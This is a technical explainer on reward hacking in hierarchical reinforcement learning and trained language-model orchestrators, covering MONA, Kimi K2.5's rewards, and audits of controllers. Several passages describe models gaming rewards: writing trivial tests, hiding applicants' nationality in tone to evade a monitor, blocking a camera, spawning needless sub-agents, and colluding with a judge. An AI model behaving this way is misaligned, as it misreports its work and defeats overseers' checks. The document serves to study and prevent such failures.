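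If a finite set of policies contains at least two with different visit counts, however, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor ranks them all equally. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the designer's proxy may still be hackable.

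A controller that can choose at random from a finite library of sub-policies has infinitely many policies, one for each possible set of probabilities, so it does not belong with the finite sets. Suppose the household robot has one sub-policy per room and earns proxy reward for the attic and the bedroom. The rewards were unhackable when the robot chose its rooms with certainty, but random choice makes them hackable. A controller that cleans the attic on half of all days and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 under the proxy, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0. The second controller is better under the true reward, with a return of 1 compared with 0.5 for the first.

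Skalse and colleagues do not discuss hierarchies, but their arguments extend to several kinds of controller:

- If the controller draws one complete plan at the start of each run, with any probabilities, the result for all stochastic policies applies. One of their proofs works by mixing the best and worst policies in varying proportions, and it needs only a set that contains every mixture of its members.
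- If the controller draws a new sub-policy at every decision, and all sub-policies run for the same time, its task is itself an MDP in which the sub-policies take the place of actions. The result for all stochastic policies again applies, provided that the controller's states are finite in number and all reachable.
- If the controller always makes the same choice in the same state, and there are finitely many states, the result for finite sets applies.

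If a controller can use only some mixtures of sub-policies, an unhackable proxy of the kind Skalse and colleagues were looking for may or may not exist. They give an example of each case, both with restricted infinite sets of policies. Policy-gradient training shifts choice probabilities continuously, so the case with no such proxy can apply to a controller during training, even if the engineers later make it always pick the most probable sub-policy.

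If a proxy is hackable, a harmful trade is possible, but training may not find it. The definition also counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, which training is unlikely to discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which training on a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes both returns rose at first, and then the true return collapsed while the proxy return kept rising, so good results early in training are weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

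Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimize a reward have to limit either the available policies or the optimization. A frozen library of sub-policies partly limits the available policies, which is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that their frozen sub-policy blocked many unnatural movements. But the controller can still put the remaining behaviours in any order.

### Two acceptable behaviours in the wrong order

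In this invented example, the delivery robot whose parcel can hold a fire door open runs two sub-policies in each episode. Sub-policy A sets down a parcel, and sub-policy B opens the door, which normally closes by itself. The proxy measures how much work the robot gets done and how quickly, but not whether the door can close. The four possible sequences score as follows.

| Sequence | Proxy return | True return |
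|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 6 | 6 |
| A, then B | 8 | 7 |
| B, then B | 10 | 8 |
| B, then A | 11 | 2 |

An engineer who tests each sub-policy by running it twice finds nothing wrong, since BB beats AA on both measures. Halving the scores gives A 3 per run on both measures, and B 5 per run under the proxy and 4 in truth. The predicted score for a sequence with one run of each is therefore 8 under the proxy and 7 in truth, which matches AB. But BA leaves a parcel in the open doorway, and it scores 3 more than predicted under the proxy and 5 less in truth.

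The controller's ordinary update leads it to BA. Suppose rewards arrive after each sub-policy and are not discounted. Choosing B first earns 5. After that, a second B earns another 5 and A earns 6, so the controller learns to follow B with A. The update adds this 6 to the estimate for starting with B, which becomes 11, while the estimate for starting with A is 3 + 5 = 8. The controller therefore settles on BA, the sequence with the lowest true return. Its proxy return is 1 higher than that of BB, but its true return is 6 lower.

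The proxy would be safe without the sequence BA. For the other three sequences, the true return is 3 plus half the proxy return, so both measures rank them, and any random mixtures of them, in the same order. The designer could exclude BA by removing B's exit states from A's initiation set, but would first have to know about the interaction, which does not show up in AA or BB.

### MONA and plans that need several steps

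Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. This fails if they cannot recognise the behaviour as bad. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does not depend on detection. The paper distinguishes single-step hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of them enough by itself.

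Because an ordinary agent maximises later rewards as well as immediate ones, it can learn an early step whose only use is to make a later exploit possible. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer considers useful. It gets no extra reward for preparation that makes sense only as part of an exploit.

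Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on single policies in three settings. In the first, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write the program. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program then earned reward for the share of these tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high training reward, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests.

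MONA used the same rewards, but the program's score did not affect the training of the test-writing step. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests. This result is based on ten runs of each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. This may have affected what it explored, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary use.

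The second setting tested whether a model would pass hidden information to its own later step. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and this decision matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases.

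With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to describe the finances of English applicants in a more negative tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

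The monitor had little effect in this experiment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The intended solution was to push in one box, but the agent could push in both, for a reward of 2, by using a box to block the camera. This gives a higher total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while fully myopic agents did not.

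Here the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that solved the task properly, then added varying amounts of random error. With a lot of error, fully myopic agents tended to fail at the task. Agents that looked a few more steps ahead performed well without hacking, so there was a useful middle range for how far ahead to look. The appendix also describes an auction between two agents, where the researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. Training never settled on collusion, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

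### What MONA costs and where it stops working

MONA almost by definition earns less training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan task, the lost reward came from discrimination that nobody wanted. But the method can miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

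The loss in performance depends on how good the approval is. If the approval reflects an expert's expected future return, the learned policy does at least as well as that expert. If it reflects an optimal policy's future return, the learned policy is optimal. The proofs of both results assume that the training reward is optimized perfectly. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they judged that monitoring and correcting the reward was adequate for the risks.

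Hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model decided each loan from the rewritten application, and the result served as approval for the rewrite. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen model to the rewarded decision. A designer of a two-level system might make the same mistake by running frozen sub-policies after each of the controller's choices and using their return as approval. This is an inference, since the loan experiment had no controller or sub-policies.

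In a two-level system, MONA would naturally treat each run of a sub-policy as one step. Without any approval, this would not prevent the harmful sequence in the delivery robot example. A myopic controller starts with B, which earns 5 compared with 3 for A, and then picks A, which earns 6 compared with 5. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can happen to take the first step of an exploit if that step earns a high reward by itself.

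Now suppose that B earns only 2 as a first choice and the totals in the table stay the same. Ordinary training still leads to BA, because its total is still 11. A myopic controller starts with A and continues with B, for a true return of 7. It avoids the exploit but also misses BB, which is worth 8.

To prevent the exploit in the original version, the overseer must rate A more than 1 point below B whenever the fire door is open. This requires judging a single decision in a visible situation, which is easier than judging a long plan. If the harm happens within one run of a sub-policy, MONA offers no protection at this step size. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

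### The hope that hierarchy would make oversight easier

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that hierarchical reinforcement learning could help with rewards that take a lot of time to evaluate. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot might want to know how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Such an inspection would take too long to repeat for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, which omit part of the intent.

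In a hierarchy, the top level makes only a few abstract decisions, so it may be able to learn from rare rewards. The lower levels receive frequent artificial rewards for completing the tasks set by the level above. If a controller needs fewer evaluations, the designer can put more effort into each one, so that the reward leaves out less of the intent.

The suggestion came with a caution, in a footnote, that the lower-level agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve the human's. A hierarchy therefore adds a second reward that can be wrong. Giving a reward less often also doesn't make it more complete, unless the designer uses the saved effort to improve it. The delivery robot would learn BA just as well from a single proxy score at the end of each run.

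### Separate rewards for choosing and executing

A hierarchy gives the designer a second place to express intent. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, point out that people often care which subtasks an agent performs, in what order, and how. An ordinary "flat" reward depends only on the current state and primitive action, so it cannot encode a preference such as "deliver all the supplies of one type before switching to another" if the state does not record what the agent delivered last.

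Their approach uses one reward for each level:

- The controller's reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous sub-policy o⁻, the state s and the next sub-policy o. It can therefore express preferences about order.
- The sub-policy's reward, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the state, the current sub-policy o and the primitive action a. It can therefore penalise an action during one subtask and allow it during another.

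Both are added to the usual rewards for completing the task and its subtasks. In the delivery example, r_H could directly penalise choosing A after B. A flat reward could do the same if the state recorded the previous sub-policy or the open door, so the advantage of the two-level form depends partly on what the designer has included in the state.

Qian and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to turn written wishes into reward code, generating 24 candidates for each task and type of reward. They discarded code that did not run, trained sub-policies on the rest, and kept the sub-policies that completed their subtasks. They then trained controllers and kept those that completed the overall task. They compared this method with flat rewards written by the same model and with agents trained on the task reward alone.

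All three test environments were simulated two-level systems. In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on the next and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In iTHOR, a simulated household, it had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternate between them, and keep away from a stool when handling eggs. In Kitchen, it had to chop salad ingredients in a particular order, using fixed sub-policies. The table gives the share of policies that got the highest possible combined score for the task and the written wishes.

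| Environment | Task reward only | Flat reward added | Separate rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

For both kinds of written reward, the percentages include only candidates whose policies completed the task. The samples are small (69.2%, for example, is 9 out of 13). The separate rewards also led to fewer coding errors and more often produced an agent that could complete the task.

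The flat rewards sometimes led to worse behavior than the task reward alone. In iTHOR, the average score for avoiding the stool was −23.4 with the task reward alone and −35.2 with a flat reward that was meant to penalize approaching it. The code applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down an object, so it did not discourage the agent from passing close to the stool on the way. With separate rewards, the average was −3.8.

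Some flat rewards also relied on unintended correlations. Because the code could not refer to the last item delivered, the language model inferred it from clues such as the agent's current location. A controller trained on such a reward could follow it perfectly and still choose the wrong subtask. The language model was not the only cause, since hand-written flat rewards failed on the same kind of wish.

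In Kitchen, a flat reward could in principle express the chopping order, but its code had to infer what the agent was doing from detailed coordinates, and only one flat candidate succeeded. A reward that can refer to "chop onion" as a single choice is much easier to write, which gives the 2016 hope practical support.

Qian and colleagues also asked 30 people, divided evenly between Rescue World and Kitchen, to watch videos and rate from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the written wishes. The average rating for delivering one type at a time was 4.76 with separate rewards and 2.42 with flat ones, and for the chopping order it was 4.47 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding hazards were similar under both kinds of reward, probably because the state already included whether the agent was carrying anything.

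These results cover wishes that somebody wrote down. The participants judged the videos against the same written wishes, so they were not looking for other unwanted effects. If a designer forgets to mention the fire door, neither reward will include it. Even when a wish is included, a large enough task reward can outweigh it, because training adds the two rewards together.

### Rating the parts instead of the whole

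In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) analyse the 2016 hope mathematically. They assume that people can reliably judge only short pieces of work, and ask whether those judgements are enough to train a system that produces long ones. In their example, a controller chooses the arguments of an essay and sub-policies write them out. If the essay has ten arguments of 200 words each, nobody has to judge all 2,000 words at once.

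Each of the controller's choices defines a goal state, such as the essay so far with one more argument added. A sub-policy that earned reward only for its own passage might write elegantly but leave the essay in a state that is hard to continue. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus, κ (kappa), if the sub-policy's last step ends in the goal state:

r_sub = r + κ · 1[the final state is the goal state]

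The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bonus is at least twice the number of steps in the whole task. If each word counts as a step and earns a reward of at most 1, the total reward for the essay is at most 2,000 and κ is at least 4,000. With a bonus of 4,000, a digression that earned a sub-policy 50 more would increase its expected total reward only if it reduced the chance of reaching the goal by less than 1.25 percentage points. The bonus makes exit states predictable, so the controller can plan as though each sub-policy will reach its goal.

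With numerical ratings, feedback on the parts is enough. Each passage is scored on the same scale, so the controller's reward is the sum of the scores. Yan and Lipton prove that the total shortfall from the best goal-reaching hierarchy is at most the sum of the shortfalls on the subtasks, plus a term for the remaining uncertainty, so errors on the subtasks add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm, the bound on the average shortfall halves when the number of training episodes quadruples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

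A rater must score each part in the situation where it runs. In the delivery example, B is worth 4 and the sequence BA is worth 2, so setting down a parcel in the open doorway is worth −2. A rater who sees the doorway can give that score. A rater who gives A its usual 3 misses the harm, totals BA at 7, and ranks it above AA, which is actually worth 6 to BA's 2.

Feedback on the parts may not be enough if people give only preferences, saying which of two attempts at the same part is better. Suppose raters prefer the second draft to the first for both argument X and argument Y. The drafts of X might be worth 3 and 5, and those of Y either 1 and 2 or 7 and 8. The controller should choose X if the drafts of Y are worth 1 and 2, and Y if they are worth 7 and 8, but the comparisons are the same in both cases. Yan and Lipton prove that for any deterministic method of learning the controller from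 such comparisons, there is a task on which more comparisons will not remove the shortfall.

The remedy is to have raters compare the controller's plans as well. They can judge a plan by how well the current sub-policies would carry it out, which requires them to keep track of how good those sub-policies are. Or they can assume that every sub-policy does its job perfectly, which is easier but introduces errors as long as the real sub-policies fall short. Halving the part of the error that depends on low-level comparisons takes about four times as many of those comparisons with the first method and about 16 times as many with the second.

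A rater who imagines perfect execution could also miss the kind of misuse described for frozen sub-policies. For example, a plan that starts the robot's PICK behaviour too far from the shelf looks fine to a rater who assumes that PICK will work. This extends Yan and Lipton's argument, because they study sub-policies that continue to improve.

All of these guarantees are relative to the goals the designer supplies. Yan and Lipton assume that the designer has a good function for turning each of the controller's choices into a goal state, and that some sub-policy can reach every such goal with certainty. They consider this reasonable for essays, because people know how to write an outline and expand it. They state that the learned system is only as good as this function. If the designer has several candidate functions and numerical ratings are available, an additional algorithm can learn to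 do about as well as the best candidate. But if every candidate sets goals that leave a parcel in the fire door, the best hierarchy the algorithm finds will also leave it there.

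## Controllers that direct language-model agents

Yan and Lipton analysed their essay-writing hierarchy only in theory, but developers now train language models to divide up real work in much the same way. An *orchestrator* is a model that splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents to work on them, and combines what they return. The sub-agents are usually language models too, each with its own instructions. When developers train the orchestrator by reinforcement learning on the overall result, it is a controller, and each sub-agent with its instructions is a sub-policy. The sub-agent's primitive actions are writing text and calling tools.

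### Sub-policies written in plain language

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trained orchestrator, in early 2026. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes two tools that the orchestrator uses to delegate. One creates a sub-agent from a name and a system prompt, which sets out the sub-agent's role and limits. The other sends the sub-agent a task. The sub-agent then works separately, for example by searching the web, and returns a single message. In one demonstration, the orchestrator had to build a web page about 24 hours of video-game recordings. It created 32 sub-agents, one for each video file, and later nine more to extract short clips.

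Nobody can list an orchestrator's sub-policies the way a designer can list a delivery robot's. According to the Kimi launch page, Moonshot supplies no predefined roles, so the orchestrator can write instructions that nobody has used before. If every wording counts as a separate sub-policy, training covers almost none of the possible pairs of state and sub-policy. The orchestrator has to rely on similar instructions having similar effects, which is often true of language models but not guaranteed.

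Freezing a sub-agent also constrains it less than freezing a robot's sub-policy does, because the sub-agent's behaviour still changes with every prompt. The orchestrator can therefore bring out behaviour that nobody tested. Peng and colleagues kept their controller's codes on a sphere so that it could not leave the training range, but free-text prompts have no such limit. The sub-agent also has no initiation set to restrict when it can be called, so the orchestrator can call a "fact checker" when there are no facts to check.

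Sub-agents can also run at the same time. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can start a group of them and wait for all of them to finish, using up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps in a single task.

### The three rewards in Kimi K2.5's training

During training, the sub-agents are fixed copies of the model from earlier stages of its development, small ones at first and larger ones later. Only the orchestrator's parameters change, and the messages it receives from the sub-agents count as observations of its environment. The Kimi Team froze the sub-agents partly because the final result is poor evidence of how well each one worked. The answer can be right even though one sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong even though most of them did good work. The team also wanted to avoid the instability of training both levels together.

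The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. Suppose an untrained orchestrator solves 60% of tasks alone but only 50% when it delegates, because it still divides tasks badly. With practice, it could reach 70% by delegating, but ordinary updates favour working alone, so it never gets that practice. In this case r_perf is correct, and the orchestrator fails to improve because it doesn't explore delegation enough.

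If the orchestrator is rewarded for creating sub-agents, it can collect the reward by creating ones it does not need. The Kimi Team call this *spurious parallelism* and class it as reward hacking. To prevent it, they add r_finish, which rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks. They reduce λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on these two rewards, to zero during training, so that by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the final result.

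The Kimi Team's description does not specify the exact formulas or weights, so this example uses invented ones to show how the terms interact. Suppose that r_parallel is the number of sub-agents divided by ten, r_finish is the share of them that finish, and both weights start at 0.2.

| Plan | r_perf alone | With r_parallel | With both extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
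| 3 useful sub-agents, 90% finish | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 10 sub-agents with badly divided tasks, 20% finish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 10 sub-agents with trivial tasks, all finish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With r_parallel as the only extra reward, a plan with ten sub-agents scores higher than one with three useful sub-agents, even if the ten sub-agents' tasks make no sense. Adding r_finish makes the useful plan score higher than the badly divided one. But a sub-agent whose whole task is to reply "OK" always finishes, so a plan made up of such sub-agents now scores highest. The useful plan scores higher than this trivial plan only when the weights on both rewards fall below 0.125. Even then, the orchestrator can switch to the useful plan only if it is still trying useful divisions.

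The Kimi Team also limit the time a task may take, which they measure in critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

The sum runs over the stages of the task. A single agent takes 60 steps to do three searches of 20 steps each, but an orchestrator that spends one step starting three sub-agents to run them in parallel takes 21 critical steps. The training tasks are hard to complete within the limits by working one step at a time, so they favour delegation even without an instruction to delegate. Needless sub-agents earn no credit under this measure, but they carry little penalty. Seven more that each stop after two steps would leave the total at 21.

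In their account of the training, the Kimi Team mention serial collapse and spurious parallelism but do not report how often either occurred or compare the results with a run that lacked the extra rewards. The launch page calls serial collapse "a common failure mode", also without a figure. The training curves show accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together, which is evidence that the orchestrator did not collapse into working alone. However, the curves do not rule out needless sub-agents, which would also increase the amount of parallel work.

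The final scores also leave open how much of the gain comes from choosing sub-agents well. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% with sub-agents and 60.6% without them. Much of this gap comes from the limited amount of text a single agent can hold at once, since a single agent that discarded its history whenever it ran out of room scored 74.9%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items of information, the score rose from 72.7% without sub-agents to 79.0% with them, and the system reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. Each sub-agent in the BrowseComp runs could take up to 100 steps of its own, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

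### Failures across trained orchestrators

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works published up to May 2026, including training methods, benchmarks and industrial systems. It divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which sub-agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. None of the surveyed works explicitly trains the decision to stop. Their systems stop at a fixed limit or when an outside check recognises the answer.

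The surveyed methods also differ in which level they train. Puppeteer, like Kimi K2.5, freezes the sub-agents and trains only the orchestrator, using a second network that learns to estimate how good the orchestrator's choices are. WideSeek-R1 trains a lead agent and its sub-agents together. M-GRPO also trains both levels but gives each its own learning signal. In Zhang's view, training only the orchestrator takes the least compute and is the safest for assigning credit, although it cannot improve the sub-agents. Joint training can, but it tends to become unstable unless the method adjusts the learning signal separately for each agent.

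Besides serial collapse and spurious parallelism, Zhang lists these failures:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| One dominant sub-agent | The orchestrator gives nearly every task to a sub-agent that is slightly better than average |
| Excess communication | Agents send more or longer messages because a judge rewards each message |
| Needless tool calls | Agents call redundant tools because successful calls earn reward |
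| Free-riding | A sub-agent contributes little but shares the team's reward |
| Copied summaries | The orchestrator copies sub-agents' reports into its main record, which makes progress look greater than it is |
| Change of team size | A rule learned with one number of sub-agents meets a different number in use |
| Collusion with the judge | The model and the language model that scores it drift together until the score means little |

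Zhang and the Kimi Team describe serial collapse differently. Zhang places it late in training, when the extra rewards fade, while the Kimi Team describe a trap that r_parallel helps the orchestrator escape. The Kimi Team developed the system, so their account is the better guide to it. But a late collapse is possible wherever delegation adds nothing to the final result, and in that case working alone may be the right choice.

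Most of these failures waste computation or reduce the variety of approaches a team tries. Collusion with the judge is more serious because it disables a check on the system's work. But no failure in the list involves an orchestrator delegating against a stated safety rule, for example by asking a sub-agent to open files the designer had put off limits. Zhang's discussion of safety deals mainly with attackers. A malicious web page might contain an instruction that one sub-agent repeats in its summary and the orchestrator then follows. This danger of delegation comes from the attacker's text, not from a learned selection rule.

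This is weak evidence that trained orchestrators respect safety rules, because few researchers have tested whether they do. Most benchmarks in the survey measure only whether the system completed the task. Zhang also found no work that trains an orchestrator to stay easy for people to redirect while it runs.

In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, a model learned to give a frozen model hints about nationality, which comes closer to violating stated intent. An orchestrator could pass forbidden information to a frozen sub-agent in the same way, but this is an inference, because the trained model in that experiment did not create sub-agents or choose among them.

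### Changing one part of a plan

Training on the final result gives an orchestrator little information about which of its decisions helped. In Kimi K2.5's training, the orchestrator attempts each task several times, and each attempt is credited with its reward minus the group's average. If two of four attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.5. Everything the orchestrator wrote in a successful attempt then receives a credit of +0.5, including an instruction to a sub-agent that contributed nothing.

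If the needless instruction occurs equally often in good and bad attempts, it will receive about as much negative credit as positive over many attempts. But its credit stays positive if it tends to accompany a useful decision. For example, attempts that divide a question well may also happen to include a "summary expert", and the orchestrator learns to create that expert because of the unintended correlation. As Zhang points out, a record of what happened is not enough to determine whether a sub-agent was necessary, since that requires knowing what would have happened without it.

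In *COLLATOR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) determine part of this by running an altered plan. Their orchestrator writes a complete plan before any work begins. The plan gives each agent a role with a specific duty, a capacity level that determines which model does the work, and a list of the agents whose output it receives. A program checks that the plan is valid and then runs it. The reward combines success on the task with a bonus for using little text, minus a penalty for every agent, every link between agents and the length of the longest chain. Needless agents therefore lower the reward, whereas r_parallel in Kimi K2.5 initially raises it.

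During training, the method makes one of these changes to a plan:

- it deletes a link, so that one agent no longer sees another's output;
- it replaces an agent's specific duty with the generic duty for its role;
- it lowers an agent's capacity by one level.

It then runs the altered plan and calculates

ΔR = R(original plan) − R(altered plan)

If ΔR is positive, the update makes the original wording of that field more likely than the altered wording, and if ΔR is negative, it does the reverse. This comparison directly credits only the words in the altered field, while the usual group comparison still trains the plan as a whole. The method ignores very small differences and caps the influence of large ones.

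Suppose a plan for an arithmetic problem has an analyst, a solver and a checker, and earns a reward of 1.20. Without the link from the analyst to the checker, the answer is still right and the agents process less text, so the reward rises to 1.25. ΔR, the reward with the link minus the reward without it, is −0.05, so the link becomes less likely in future plans. Without the link from the solver to the checker, the final answer is wrong and the reward falls to 0.10. ΔR is then 1.10, so the update makes that link more likely.

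Chen and colleagues tested the method on six sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Its average score was 90.7%, compared with 88.5% for the next-best method, a fixed tree of agents. They also trained the orchestrator without the altered plans to isolate the effect of those plans.

| Test | Accuracy without altered plans | Accuracy with them | Change in text processed |
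|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.08% | 84.32% | −15.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.40% | 94.32% | −10.2% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 85.43% | 86.22% | −31.7% |

The savings are clearer than the gains in accuracy. AQuA's test set has 254 questions, so the improvement there is two more correct answers. When the researchers left out the changes of capacity, accuracy on AQuA fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but the agents processed about 75% more text. This suggests that the comparisons helped the orchestrator stop assigning expensive models to easy work.

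All three changes simplify a plan, so they can show that an ingredient was not worth including, but not that a missing one would have helped. None of them removes an agent, so the method discourages needless agents mainly through the penalty in the reward. Changing one field at a time can also mislead when two fields do the same job. If a plan has two checkers and either would catch a mistake, downgrading one may make no difference, although downgrading both would.

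A more basic limit is that ΔR shows what earned the reward, whether or not the designer wanted it. Suppose one agent's duty is to look for a file that contains the answers. Replacing this with a generic duty would lower the reward, so the method would reinforce the original wording more precisely than ordinary training does. If the reward is hackable, better credit assignment may help the orchestrator hack it. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, and their tests included no constraint that a successful plan could violate.

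### Sub-policies without names

An inspector can at least read an orchestrator's instructions. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, built a two-level system in which the controller instead directly changes the internal activations of a frozen sequence model. The sequence model is built like a language model, but it predicts an agent's next action rather than the next word.

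In the tasks, an agent has to visit coloured locations in a particular order while avoiding walls and other colours. One version is a grid world, and the other uses a simulated four-legged robot that the system controls joint by joint. The sequence model learned from recordings of expert agents' observations and actions, without rewards or labels for the location each agent was heading for.

The researchers first checked whether the model had nevertheless learned to represent these destinations. In the grid world, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the current destination from the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The probe became more confident of the correct destination as the agent moved and revealed more of its intention. They then tested whether changing the activations could send the agent somewhere else. At one layer,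 they replaced the activations e with

e + Ue

where U is a matrix, a table of numbers that training adjusts. With one matrix for each destination, and labels to show which matrix to use when, the frozen model completed new tasks with a high success rate. These tasks had longer sequences than the recordings and visited the locations in new orders. Each matrix therefore turns the model into a sub-policy for reaching one kind of place.

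Next, Kobayashi and colleagues removed the labels. They trained another network, which they call a metacontroller, to produce the matrices from short codes so that the frozen model could better predict the actions in the recordings. During this stage the metacontroller could use the whole recording, including later events, to infer where the agent was going. A switching unit determined when to change matrices. Although the recordings did not mark where one destination ended and another began, the metacontroller learned to keep a matrix for many steps and then switch. In these tasks, each matrix corresponded to a sub-policy for moving towards a meaningful subgoal.

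In the last stage, reinforcement learning trained a controller to choose the codes. The controller received the frozen model's activations as input, and the model was part of its environment. Because each choice lasted many steps, the controller explored randomly by trying a few destinations in different orders instead of thousands of separate movements. It learned tasks with rare rewards that the sequence model failed to learn through ordinary reinforcement learning. It also started with a higher success rate than CompILE, an earlier method for finding sub-policies in recordings, and learned more efficiently.

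The experiments tested whether the controller could complete tasks, not whether it chose codes for the intended reasons. Checking the reasons would be harder than with an orchestrator, because an engineer cannot read a code as an instruction and has to run it from many states to work out what it does. Even then, the code may lead to different behaviour in states nobody tried.

A probe can help only if someone already knows what to look for. Kobayashi and colleagues knew every possible destination because they had designed the tasks, but a language model trained on varied text may have sub-policies that nobody has thought to list. A classifier like theirs picks from a fixed set of answers, so it would label a code for an unlisted behaviour as whichever listed destination fitted best.

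## Auditing which sub-policy is chosen and why

An engineer cannot tell from the return whether a controller chooses its sub-policies for the intended reasons, and so has to compare its choices with the intended selection rule. Records of ordinary operation are the easiest place to start. But they contain only the situations that happened to occur, so the engineer also has to create situations in which the intended rule and other likely rules lead to different choices.

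### Writing down the rule and logging the choices

The designer should write down the intended selection rule before observing the controller, because it is easy to justify a choice after seeing it. The rule should state when the controller should choose each sub-policy, why, and which features should make no difference. For the delivery robot, it might read: "Choose CUT if and only if the loading bay is empty, because CUT is faster but hits anything in the bay. The colour of the wall lamp should make no difference." The engineer can then test whether the lamp's colour affects the choice.

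Each time the controller makes a choice, the system then logs:

- the controller's full input, along with relevant facts it does not receive, such as the lorry schedule;
- the sub-policies it could have started, with the probability or estimated value it gave each one;
- the sub-policy it chose, and whether the state met that sub-policy's start conditions;
- the exit state, the running time, the reward and the reason the sub-policy stopped.

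The list of available sub-policies helps prevent the common mistake of reading a forced choice as a preference. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) describes a driving system whose controller can choose only among options whose initiation sets contain the current state. If only one option is available, choosing it provides no evidence about the selection rule. The probabilities can show that a feature influences the controller even when it doesn't change the most likely choice. If the probability of CUT drops from 0.95 to 0.55 when the lamp turns red, the lamp affects the controller even though CUT is still the more likely choice.

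The engineer also needs measures that are not part of the reward, such as counts of collisions, damaged parcels and fire doors that cannot close. In the fire-door example, a count of blocked doors would have exposed the harmful sequence immediately. If the designer later adds that count to the reward, the controller trains on it, and the count is no longer an independent check.

### What the log can reveal

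Suppose the robot with the lamp rule makes 300 ordinary decisions. On average, the lamp is green while the bay is occupied in three of them, and the robot drives into the bay each time. A controller that follows the camera but mistakes 2% of occupied bays for empty ones would also have about three collisions, since the bay is occupied in 153 of the 300 decisions. But the lamp rule's collisions all happen when the lamp is green, whereas nearly all of the other controller's happen when it is red. Comparing choices by situation can therefore reveal a fault that the collision totals don't show.

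This comparison still doesn't prove that the lamp caused the choice. Lorries that arrive while the lamp is green are unscheduled, and they may be smaller or park where the camera sees them poorly. A controller that ignored the lamp could therefore have most of its collisions while the lamp is green.

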